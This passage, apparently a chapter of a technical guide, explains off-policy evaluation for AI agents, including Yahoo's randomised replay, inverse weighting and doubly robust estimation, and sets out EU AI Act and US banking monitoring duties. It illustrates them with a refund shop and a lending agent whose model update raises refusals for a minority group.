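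## Estimating the outcomes of decisions that were not taken

Replay can tell the refund shop that 9% of decisions change, but not whether the new ones are better. Suppose the March agent refused a refund for a scratched lamp, the customer complained and never came back, and today's version approves the same request. The record contains only what happened after the refusal, so nobody knows what an approval would have led to. The customer might have stayed, or the claim might have been false.

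More analysis of the same log can't determine the outcomes of decisions the agent didn't take. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) proves this for agent workflows whose logs contain only complete runs, where a developer wants to know if skipping a step would have been harmless. The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical logs. Skipping the step never lowers the score in the first world, but lowers it for some tasks in the second. Telling them apart requires either an extra assumption or records of runs in which the agent skipped the step.

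*Off-policy evaluation* uses one policy's records to estimate how well another policy would perform ("policy" here means behaviour, not written rules). It needs a log in which similar cases sometimes received different decisions.

### Random choices on Yahoo's front page

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested the simplest of these methods on Yahoo's news page. For some visitors, Yahoo filled the main slot with an article drawn at random from a pool of about 20. It logged the visitor's features, the article and whether the visitor clicked. The researchers could then evaluate a new selection rule:

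1. Take a logged visit and work out which article the new rule would have shown.
2. If Yahoo showed that article, keep the visit and its outcome.
3. Otherwise, ignore the visit.
4. Divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

With K articles, a random draw matches the rule's choice with probability 1/K, regardless of the visitor or which article the rule selects. The kept visits are therefore a random sample of all visits, and each one records the outcome of the choice the rule would have made.

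Without random logging, the method can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose the shop wants to evaluate a version that approves every refund. The shop counts a case as ending well if the customer doesn't complain again and nobody later finds the claim false.

| | With a photograph | Without a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the log | 500 | 500 |
| Approved refunds that end well | 90% | 50% |
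| March agent's approval rate | 90% | 10% |

Approving everything would end well in 70% of cases. But the March agent approved 450 requests with a photograph and 50 without, and (405 + 25) ÷ 500 = 86% of those ended well. It approved mainly the safe requests, so the kept cases make approval look safer than it is. If the shop had decided each request by coin toss, it would have kept about 250 of each kind and got the correct 70%.

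Li and colleagues logged about 40 million visits over ten days in November 2009 in which the article shown was chosen at random. Over the same days, another group of visitors saw the article that an existing algorithm rated best, with the ratings updated every five minutes. The researchers replayed the algorithm's choices on the random log and compared the resulting click rates with the live ones. The rates were very close, both for individual articles and for each day's total, and the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits kept in the replay.

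Visitors in the live group saw the same article repeatedly, which probably made them less likely to click. For the comparison, the researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one article as a single visit.

They also tested rules that learn from clicks as they go. During these tests, Yahoo's editors sometimes forced an article into the slot, and the log didn't record when. This changed the live click rates from day to day, but by similar proportions for the different rules. The replay could therefore compare the rules with each other but not predict their exact live rates.

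The method discards most of the logged data. With 20 options, it keeps about 1 event in 20, so 40 million events become 2 million. A shop with 2,000 cases and 20 options would keep about 100, and a measured success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Random logging also means making some poor decisions while it runs. A news site can tolerate showing some dull articles, but few shops would pay refunds at random, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniform randomness may be too much for risky applications.

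### Weighting unequal choices

The shop doesn't need equal probabilities if it knows what they were. *Inverse weighting* divides each matching outcome by the probability that the old version would take that action:

estimated success rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (outcome ÷ p) over the matching cases

Here n is the number of all logged cases, the outcome is 1 or 0, and p is the old version's probability of the logged action. In the refund example, each approval with a photograph counts 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times, and each approval without one counts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times:

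(405 ÷ 0.9 + 25 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = (450 + 250) ÷ 1,000 = 70%

Weighting removes the bias, but 50 cases now represent half of the traffic, so the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 3 if the shop had observed approvals in all 1,000 cases. The recorded probabilities also have to be correct. If the true approval rate without a photograph was 5% but the record gives 10%, the log will contain about half as many such approvals as expected, and the estimate will fall to about 57.5%. If the March agent never approved such requests, the log will contain no such approvals to weight.

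Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, add a model that predicts the outcome of each decision. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from those predictions and uses the matching cases to correct them, dividing each difference between outcome and prediction by p. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of all approved refunds end well. Among the matching cases, those with a photograph have 45 more successes than predicted (405 against 360), and those without have 15 fewer (25 against 40). The corrected total is 800 + 45 ÷ 0.9 − 15 ÷ 0.1 = 700 in 1,000, which is correct although the model was wrong. If the model had correctly predicted 90% with a photograph and 50% without, the corrections would average zero, and wrong probabilities would not bias the estimate. The method therefore needs either the model or the probabilities to be accurate, but not both.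 On nine public datasets, its typical error was smaller than that of inverse weighting on seven, equal on one and slightly larger on one.

### Why agents are harder

Decision records for agents rarely include the probability of each possible action. Token probabilities, when a service returns them, give the chance of only one line of reasoning, and an agent can reach "approve" by many. If the old version is still available, the shop can run each case 20 times and count the approvals, but an action with a 1% chance will usually not appear in those runs.

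Using estimated probabilities also requires assuming that the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and its outcome. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that this assumption holds automatically when the organisation draws actions at random with probabilities it has chosen. The assumption can fail in ordinary logs. If staff send difficult customers to a stronger model and don't record why, that model's outcomes will look worse than they should. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies this problem and draws on methods that combine ordinary logs with randomised data.

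Most agents are also close to deterministic on most cases. If the old version always refuses a request that the new one always approves, the old records will contain no approvals of that request, however many records there are. Yet this is the kind of change the shop most wants to understand. Inverse weighting can use only cases on which the old version's decisions varied, or similar cases that it decided differently.

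Matches are even rarer in long runs. If the old and new versions have an independent 50% chance of agreeing at each step, they agree on all ten steps of a run with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so about two of 2,000 logged runs would match. At 90% agreement per step, 35% would match, but the shop would have less to learn from comparing such similar versions. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) shows that knowing the logging policy's action probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. In its example, the logging policy takes each action with probability at least 1/6, but a run is informative about the new policy only if its actions match the new policy's choices at every step.

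### Attempts with language models

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested inverse weighting on language models' answers to 4,961 prompts. It compared five configurations and measured how often each method identified the better configuration in a pair. A standard version of inverse weighting was right 38% of the time. Smoothing the weights so that a few answers no longer dominated raised this to 47%, which is no better than guessing.

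They attribute the failure to low coverage. For configurations that differed meaningfully, only 19% to 49% of the old answers resembled what the new configuration would typically write. They recommend at least 70% before anyone relies on a log. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable. The weights for a copy of the old model varied widely when they should all have been equal.

Landesberg and Narayan got much better results with a different approach. They generated new answers, scored them with a cheap grader, and corrected the scores using more expensive labels for a small sample. This method picked the better configuration 94% of the time on average. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the result shows agreement with a stronger model, not with users. A replay can generate new answers in the same way, but finding out whether a customer comes back requires live use.

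Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for short outputs, near-identical models and choices among tools. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied weighting to tool choices. Their health coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and could answer briefly or in detail. The log contained no probabilities, so they fitted a model to estimate them.

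Always using a tool had a higher combined score than never using one (0.304 against 0.044), but the intervals overlapped and the lead depended on how the researchers weighted the parts of the score. Without those weights, always using a tool did slightly worse on both the objective measure and satisfaction. It appeared clearly harmful for users with low health literacy and high confidence. The pilot had only seven users, and the method judged each turn separately, so it couldn't measure how an early tool call affected the rest of a conversation.

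*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses human labels for an old model's answers to correct automatic grades for a new model's answers. It gives more weight to old answers that are close in meaning to the new ones, and it does not use probabilities. The method assumes that the grader makes similar mistakes on similar answers.

In eight comparisons, the method estimated the new model's win rate against other models with an average error of 1 to 10 points, compared with 6.5 to 13 for doubly robust estimation. In six of the eight, the average error was larger than the 2 points by which the refund shop's approval rate shifted. The method also handles only single answers, not runs in which an agent acts and then responds to what happens.

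Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) address whole runs in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Across their four test environments, the weights needed for inverse weighting spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so a single run could outweigh all the others. They instead trained a simulator on old runs. After each of the new agent's actions, the simulator produces the environment's response, until the task ends.

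The simulator ranked agents well, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 with their real performance (1 would be a perfect ranking). The next-best method reached 0.48, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of that to a numerical artefact. But most of the rankings compared five versions of one agent that differed only in how many of their actions were replaced with random ones, from none to all. Distinguishing an agent from a half-random copy is much easier than distinguishing two careful releases. The test also checked only whether the simulator put the agents in the right order, not whether it estimated their success rates accurately. The simulator feeds its responses into the new model's internal representations, which users of a hosted model can't access.

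None of this work shows that an organisation can use an ordinary agent log to measure a change of a few points in real outcomes. The refund shop can still calculate bounds on the possible change, or collect the missing evidence for the cases where the decision flipped.

### How far outcomes can move

If every case that didn't flip keeps its outcome, only the outcomes of the flipped 9% can change, so a yes-or-no success rate can rise or fall by at most 9 percentage points.

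The recorded outcomes narrow this range further. Suppose 120 of the 180 flipped cases originally succeeded and 60 failed. The success rate on the 2,000 replayed cases could then fall by at most 6 points, if every success became a failure, or rise by at most 3 points, if every failure became a success. A release that flipped only 2% of decisions could change the rate by at most 2 points, so a team could confirm that it stayed within a 3-point limit on the replay set without collecting new outcomes.

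This bound depends on several conditions:

- **Unflipped cases really keep their outcomes.** Two approvals may differ in the amount paid, the delay or the tone of the reply, and any of these could affect whether the customer complains. The comparison has to include every difference that matters to the outcome.
- **The replay matches live use.** As with OpenAI's forecasts, a faulty replay environment or a change in what people request would break the match.
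- **The outcome has a fixed range.** For money, the shop has to multiply by the largest possible change per case. If each flip can change the payout by at most $200, the average can move by 9% × $200 = $18 per request.

The 9% is an estimate, so the flip rate across all traffic could be just over 10%, or higher if flips cluster within sessions.

Random variation makes the bound wider than necessary. If the old version approves a request half the time and the new one approves it 60% of the time, a single replay flips the decision half the time, but the chance that the case ends well can change by at most 10 percentage points. By running each case many times, the shop can replace the flip rate with the average size of the change in approval probability, which is never larger than the flip rate.

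### Reviewing or randomising the flips

People can review the 180 flips instead of all 2,000 cases. They should see the two decisions in random order, without knowing which version made which, and only the facts available at the time. Suppose they prefer the new decision in 100 cases and the old one in 50, and can't choose in 30. The share of correct decisions has then risen by (100 − 50) ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 points. Depending on the undecided cases, the rise could be from 1 to 4 points.

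This assumes the reviewers can recognise the right decision from the record. They may be able to tell whether a refund followed the shop's rules, but they can only guess whether it would have kept the customer. The review also misses mistakes that both versions make, although these don't affect the difference between them.

To measure real outcomes, the shop can run a small trial on new requests. Both versions decide each request before either acts. If they agree, the shop carries out the decision. If they disagree, the shop chooses between the two decisions by coin toss and records the outcome.

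A coin toss would assign about 900 of 10,000 requests, 450 to each version. If about 80% of cases end well, the estimated effect on the overall success rate would have a standard error of 0.24 points. An ordinary trial that gave each version 5,000 requests would have a standard error of 0.8 points, because it also includes the chance variation in thousands of cases that the change can't affect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains this advantage for website tests, where analysts call the method *triggered analysis*. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if a change affects 5% of users, leaving out the others cuts the variance about 20-fold. At 9%, the reduction is about 11-fold, which matches the shop's figures.

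Running both versions on every request takes extra computation. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) proposes checking only a sample of cases for differing outputs, and reports a 36% lower standard error in a practical test. The shop could use this sampling with an ordinary trial, but the coin-toss design needs both versions' decisions on every request.

The trial still assumes that the outcome is the same whenever both versions make the same decision. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) gives two more conditions for analysing only the affected cases. Whether a case counts as affected must not depend on which version anyone receives, and the trial must not change outcomes in the other cases. Deciding before the toss whether a case is affected helps meet the first condition. To help meet the second, the shop can toss once per customer instead of once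 per request, so that one version's refusal on Monday doesn't affect how the other version treats the same customer on Tuesday. Customers could still affect each other's outcomes by sharing their experiences.

For an agent that takes many steps, the shop can choose randomly between the versions at the first action on which they differ, then let the chosen version finish the case with the live tools. Each run then needs one random choice instead of ten matching ones.

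Some decisions are too serious to randomize. If the shop sends all disputed refunds above $150 to a person, the trial's result applies only to smaller ones. The shop now has records of those smaller refunds with a known probability of 50%, and it can use them to evaluate a third version by inverse weighting.

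## What monitoring duties require, and what replay can supply

The refund shop chose to monitor its agent, but some organisations have a legal duty to do so. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed monitoring duties, mainly for systems it classes as "high-risk". A refund agent probably wouldn't be in that class, but an agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan would be, because the Act's Annex III lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

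The Act divides the duties between the *provider* and the *deployer*. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A lender that buys an agent from a vendor is a deployer, while one that builds its own agent on a hosted model will usually be both provider and deployer.

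### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the main duties of providers and deployers.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Logs, retention and deployer monitoring (Articles 12, 19 and 26), for Annex III uses such as lending | 2 December 2027 |
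| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider's monitoring plan and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But both articles apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems take effect later, so the vendor of a lending agent probably has nothing to report before December 2027.

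If an agent is already on the EU market when the rules start, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replay can't show whether a design change is significant, because a new model might reproduce every old decision, and live data can change many decisions even when the design stays the same.

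The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which could arrive as little as three months before the duties begin for lending agents.

### What the articles require

None of these articles requires replay, although a provider can make it part of a deployer's duties.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, so a lending agent's log might comply without containing the full prompt or the snapshot needed for agent replay.

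Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* notes that other EU or national law can set a different period. Styra's 14-day default would be too short. Keeping logs for six months would meet the minimum but would not allow a comparison with last year's decisions.

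Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions call for a monthly replay, the lender would have to run one or risk breaching the article.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. This duty comes closest to requiring replay, but a provider could also meet it with complaints, audits or live statistics. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so a provider that includes replay in its plan should expect an authority to ask for the results.

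**Incident reports.** Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. According to Bluenote Logic's *Article 73*, the provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is two days for some incidents, including infringements that affect people in several member states. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, so it should run any replay on a separate copy.

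A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change of intended purpose also counts. If a vendor replaces its agent's model, an equivalence test might show that approval rates stayed within the chosen margin, but not that security or human oversight still met the requirements. An unannounced update to a hosted model might also qualify, since the definition does not depend on who makes the change.

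| Duty | What replay can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whether the record is complete enough to reproduce a decision | Events that the log missed |
| Retention | Whether old records are still usable | Whether keeping them was lawful |
| Deployer monitoring | Changed decisions on the same cases | New kinds of case, or faults present from the start |
| Provider monitoring | How each release changes decisions | What happened to people afterwards |
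| Incident reports | The likely cause, and which other cases it affected | Whether a decision broke the law |
| Substantial modification | Whether decisions changed, and by how much | Whether the provider planned the change |

The Omnibus also strengthens the position of companies that build on someone else's system. A company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one, or substantially modifies one, can become its new provider. The original provider then has to disclose known failure modes and give reasonable technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. These agreements could usefully require notice of model updates and temporary access to the old version for replay.

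### A lending agent that refuses one group more often

Suppose a lender starts using a vendor's agent in January 2028. Each month, it replays 2,000 applications from January, including 400 from members of an ethnic minority. The vendor changes the model on 3 April, and the replay on 2 May gives these results:

| Applicants | Refused in January | Refused in replay | Flips to refusal | Flips to approval |
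|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (400) | 120 (30%) | 144 (36%) | 34 | 10 |
| Others (1,600) | 400 (25%) | 400 (25%) | 72 | 72 |
| All (2,000) | 520 (26%) | 544 (27.2%) | 106 | 82 |

The overall refusal rate rises by 1.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.3 points, which is entirely below the 3-point limit that the refund shop used. For the minority applicants alone, McNemar's formula gives (34 − 10)² ÷ 44 = 13.1 and a p-value of about 0.0003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lender would miss this problem if it tested only the overall rate.

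This result shows that the agent's treatment of the group has changed, but not that the new refusals are unlawful. They may have a legitimate reason, such as better use of information about existing debts. The January decisions may themselves have been discriminatory. The refusal rate was already 5 points higher for minority applicants than for other applicants, and a replay that uses January as its baseline would not flag that gap.

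A replayed refusal doesn't harm anyone, so the lender has to check its real decisions since 3 April. If there were 500 minority applicants in that month, a 6-point rise in the refusal rate would mean about 30 extra refusals. The lender also needs to test changes in its rules and data separately, as in the earlier comparison of rules and states, to rule them out as causes.

The two companies would then have to act in roughly this order:

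| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Lender | Repeats the replay, checks live decisions and asks the vendor what changed |
| 5 May: live decisions suggest a risk to fundamental rights | Lender | Informs the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspends the agent |
| 9 May: legal review finds unlawful refusals | Lender | Immediately informs the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
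| From 9 May | Vendor | Investigates, and corrects, disables or withdraws the agent |
| 24 May at the latest | Vendor | Reports the serious incident, or sooner if it finds that the agent probably caused it |

The lender must suspend the agent once it has reason to suspect a risk, so it can't wait for the legal review. The lender could also have avoided the month's delay between the update and the replay. The Act sets no replay schedule, but running the replay before accepting the new model could have prevented the 30 extra refusals.

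According to Mishcon de Reya's text, a financial institution meets the monitoring duty if it follows the internal-governance rules in EU financial law. That exception does not mention incident reports. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only incidents that involve fundamental rights, which would still include unlawful discrimination. A vendor that also makes the underlying model generally reports to the European AI Office instead of a national authority.

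The lender can run this test only if it knows which applicants belong to the minority. EU data-protection law gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, though not to data on sex or age. EU law now lets providers and deployers use specially protected data to detect bias, but only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

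A lender could therefore start by changing only the names or birthplaces in recorded applications and replaying them. This needs no information about anyone's real ethnicity, but it would miss discrimination through related facts such as postcodes. If the lender needs applicants' real ethnicities, it should leave them out of the prompts and match them to the results afterwards. It can then send the vendor the overall counts without revealing any applicant's ethnicity.

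### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

Lenders are not the only ones who find these questions difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that practitioners and researchers had described. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March as NIST AI 800-4. It imposes no duties.

The report is based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements into themes, which produced six categories of monitoring. The first two columns of the table below come from the report.

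| Category | Question | Where replay could help |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Comparing decisions on the same cases |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Finding missing records and failed calls |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Very little, since recorded users can't react |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Repeating known attacks |
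| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other directives? | Checking recorded actions against written rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Not directly |

Attendees asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and wanted baselines and thresholds for triggering a review. Replay provides a baseline, and the limits chosen for the refund shop show one way to set thresholds, but each organisation has to decide how much change it can accept.

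Missing ground truth is a harder problem. The correct answers that a monitor needs are often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Replay can't supply these answers because it compares only decisions, not their outcomes.

Logs are often scattered across systems, which makes them hard to combine. For a lending agent, the model provider might hold some of the logs, the credit bureau others and the lender the rest. Rao and colleagues also cite research on communication delays, which can make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. In that case, even a complete set of logs may not yield the exact snapshot an agent acted on.

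The study is a useful list of problems, but it doesn't show how common they are. The organisers took notes instead of recording the workshops, and a topic may have come up often only because it interested the people there. The attendees also left basic questions open, including how often to monitor and who should do it.

### US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced the main US guidance on banks' models, a 2011 document that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The new guidance covers testing, validation and ongoing monitoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies also withdrew older guidance on credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

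The guidance also excludes simple calculations and software that applies fixed rules without statistical theory. Suppose a US bank's lending agent gets a statistical credit score, applies a fixed debt limit and writes a decision. The credit-scoring model may be covered, but the agent and the debt limit are not. The bank could therefore validate the score thoroughly and still miss a change in how the agent uses it. Replaying whole decisions would help the bank detect such a change.

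The guidance contains no enforceable requirements, even for the models it covers. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticize banks when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or legal violations. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that generative and agentic tools remain subject to general expectations for bank risk management.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to manage agents. In their bulletin, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Applying rules written for slower-changing models to agents might have caused other problems, but without them, each bank must choose its own replay tests and limits.

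### How much to record

In a July article in Tech Policy Press, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that regulators expect monitoring that companies can't yet provide. They use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. They argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that the data is spread among companies that don't share it.

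Automatic checks and human reviewers add to the cost. Anthropic's real-time checks on model outputs once added 23% to the cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious cases. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend more detailed logs and checks for high-risk agents than for an agent that summarises meetings.

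They also answer the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted, while monitoring can reveal the others. They don't estimate what full logging would cost the bank, so they don't show that complete records are always unaffordable.

Replay avoids the cost of checking every decision in real time, but running the agent again can be expensive. At $5 per run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for complex agents, replaying 2,000 loan applications each month would cost $10,000 a month. A lender could run the full replay only when the model or prompt changes, or when a cheaper test detects a change.

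Sampling can also reduce the amount of data, but the sample has to be large enough to compare groups. Cybersecurity teams sometimes record one network packet in 1,000. For a lender with 20,000 applications a month, the same rate would leave only 20 cases, which is far too few. The lender can sample the extra fields that replay needs, but the AI Act still requires it to keep the system's automatic logs.

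### Full records and data protection

Agent replay needs the full context of each decision, and tianpan.co, a personal blog on AI engineering, advises companies to save it word for word. Complete records can also help a rejected applicant challenge the decision.

Data-protection law, however, limits what organisations can keep for replay. In the EU, they may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and may not keep it longer than necessary. The AI Act leaves these limits in place, apart from narrow exceptions such as the one for detecting bias. A lender therefore cannot keep all its loan files indefinitely just because it might replay them later.

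Removing names only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite the warning that times and details of an agent's activities can still identify its user, but removing those too could make the decision impossible to replay. Supporters of detailed logging can argue that strict access controls reduce the danger, though critics can respond that data can't be stolen once the lender has deleted it.

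A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed records for fewer cases. The lender could keep its ordinary logs for six months and keep the full context for a random sample of 2,000 applications for longer. It would set a deletion date for the sample and record why it chose that size. It could keep the total number of flips after deleting the files, since totals from large groups reveal little about individuals. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend building privacy into the log format from the start, including who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

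Under this compromise, the lender can't replay a decision outside the sample if someone complains about it after the ordinary logs are gone. If applicants in the sample have their data deleted, the lender should compare versions only on the remaining cases, to keep the mix of cases constant. Each replay through a hosted model also sends the personal data to the model's provider again, so the lender's contract and privacy notice have to allow this use.

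### When replay contradicts a past decision

A replay can also give an organisation a list of old decisions that its new agent would not make. In tianpan.co's example, a company tests a new model and finds that it treats 4% of refund requests differently. Most of the new answers look better, and a colleague asks what the company will do about the previous 90 days of decisions.

One reason to reopen old decisions is that a customer who was wrongly denied a refund gets no benefit from the new model performing better on average. The company also now has evidence of a possible mistake, and ignoring it may be hard to defend. But the new model may be wrong, and some of the changed decisions may be noise. If every upgrade reopened old decisions, customers could not rely on any decision, and companies would have a reason to avoid replay.

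It helps to separate decisions that were wrong at the time from decisions that only fail today's rules. Suppose the refund limit was $200 in March and is now $150:

| Decision in March | Under the March rules | Under today's rules | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved $180 | Correct | Would be refused | Leave it |
| Refused a valid $180 claim | Wrong | Refusal would be correct | Pay the customer |
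| Approved $230 | Wrong | Would be refused | Record the error; consider whether recovering the money is lawful and fair |
| Refused $230 | Correct | Refusal would be correct | Leave it |

The error in the second row is easy to miss because a replay under today's rules shows no flip, even though the shop still owes the customer $180. To find such errors, the shop has to check the March decisions against the March rules and snapshots.

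A person affected by a decision may have a claim even if the agent followed the rules of the time, because the rule itself may have been unlawful or the agent may have relied on a false record, such as one that attributed someone else's debt to that person. When the rules allowed either answer, however, a different choice by the new agent is not evidence of an error. A human reviewer should assess such a case using only the facts available at the time of the original decision.

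The blog groups decisions by whether replay is "required", "optional" or "forbidden". It puts high-impact decisions that people have a right to contest or have explained in the "required" group, citing Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but it doesn't require anyone to rerun the agent or change the result. A replay may help explain why the old agent refused a loan, though the original record is better evidence than a new model's reasoning.

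Its other two groups are more useful. Low-impact or reversible decisions, such as a poor summary of an old support ticket, may not be worth reopening. The company also should not repeat an action if that would cause new harm, as sending a corrected medical or financial message might. It can still study these cases without contacting anyone or moving money.

Disclosing an error is a separate question from reversing it. The lender might have to report discrimination to an authority even if it can no longer offer the affected applicants the same loans. It may also owe them an explanation or compensation under other laws. Approving their old applications could be harmful, since their income and debts may have changed. A person could instead review each refusal using the facts and rules of the time, and offer anyone wrongly refused a new assessment based on their current finances.

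The blog recommends choosing someone to make these decisions before the next upgrade, with agreement from the legal and product teams. For the refund shop, that person could decide in advance to pay any customer wrongly refused under the March rules, review disputed judgements above a certain amount, and leave decisions unchanged if they fail only because the limit has since changed.
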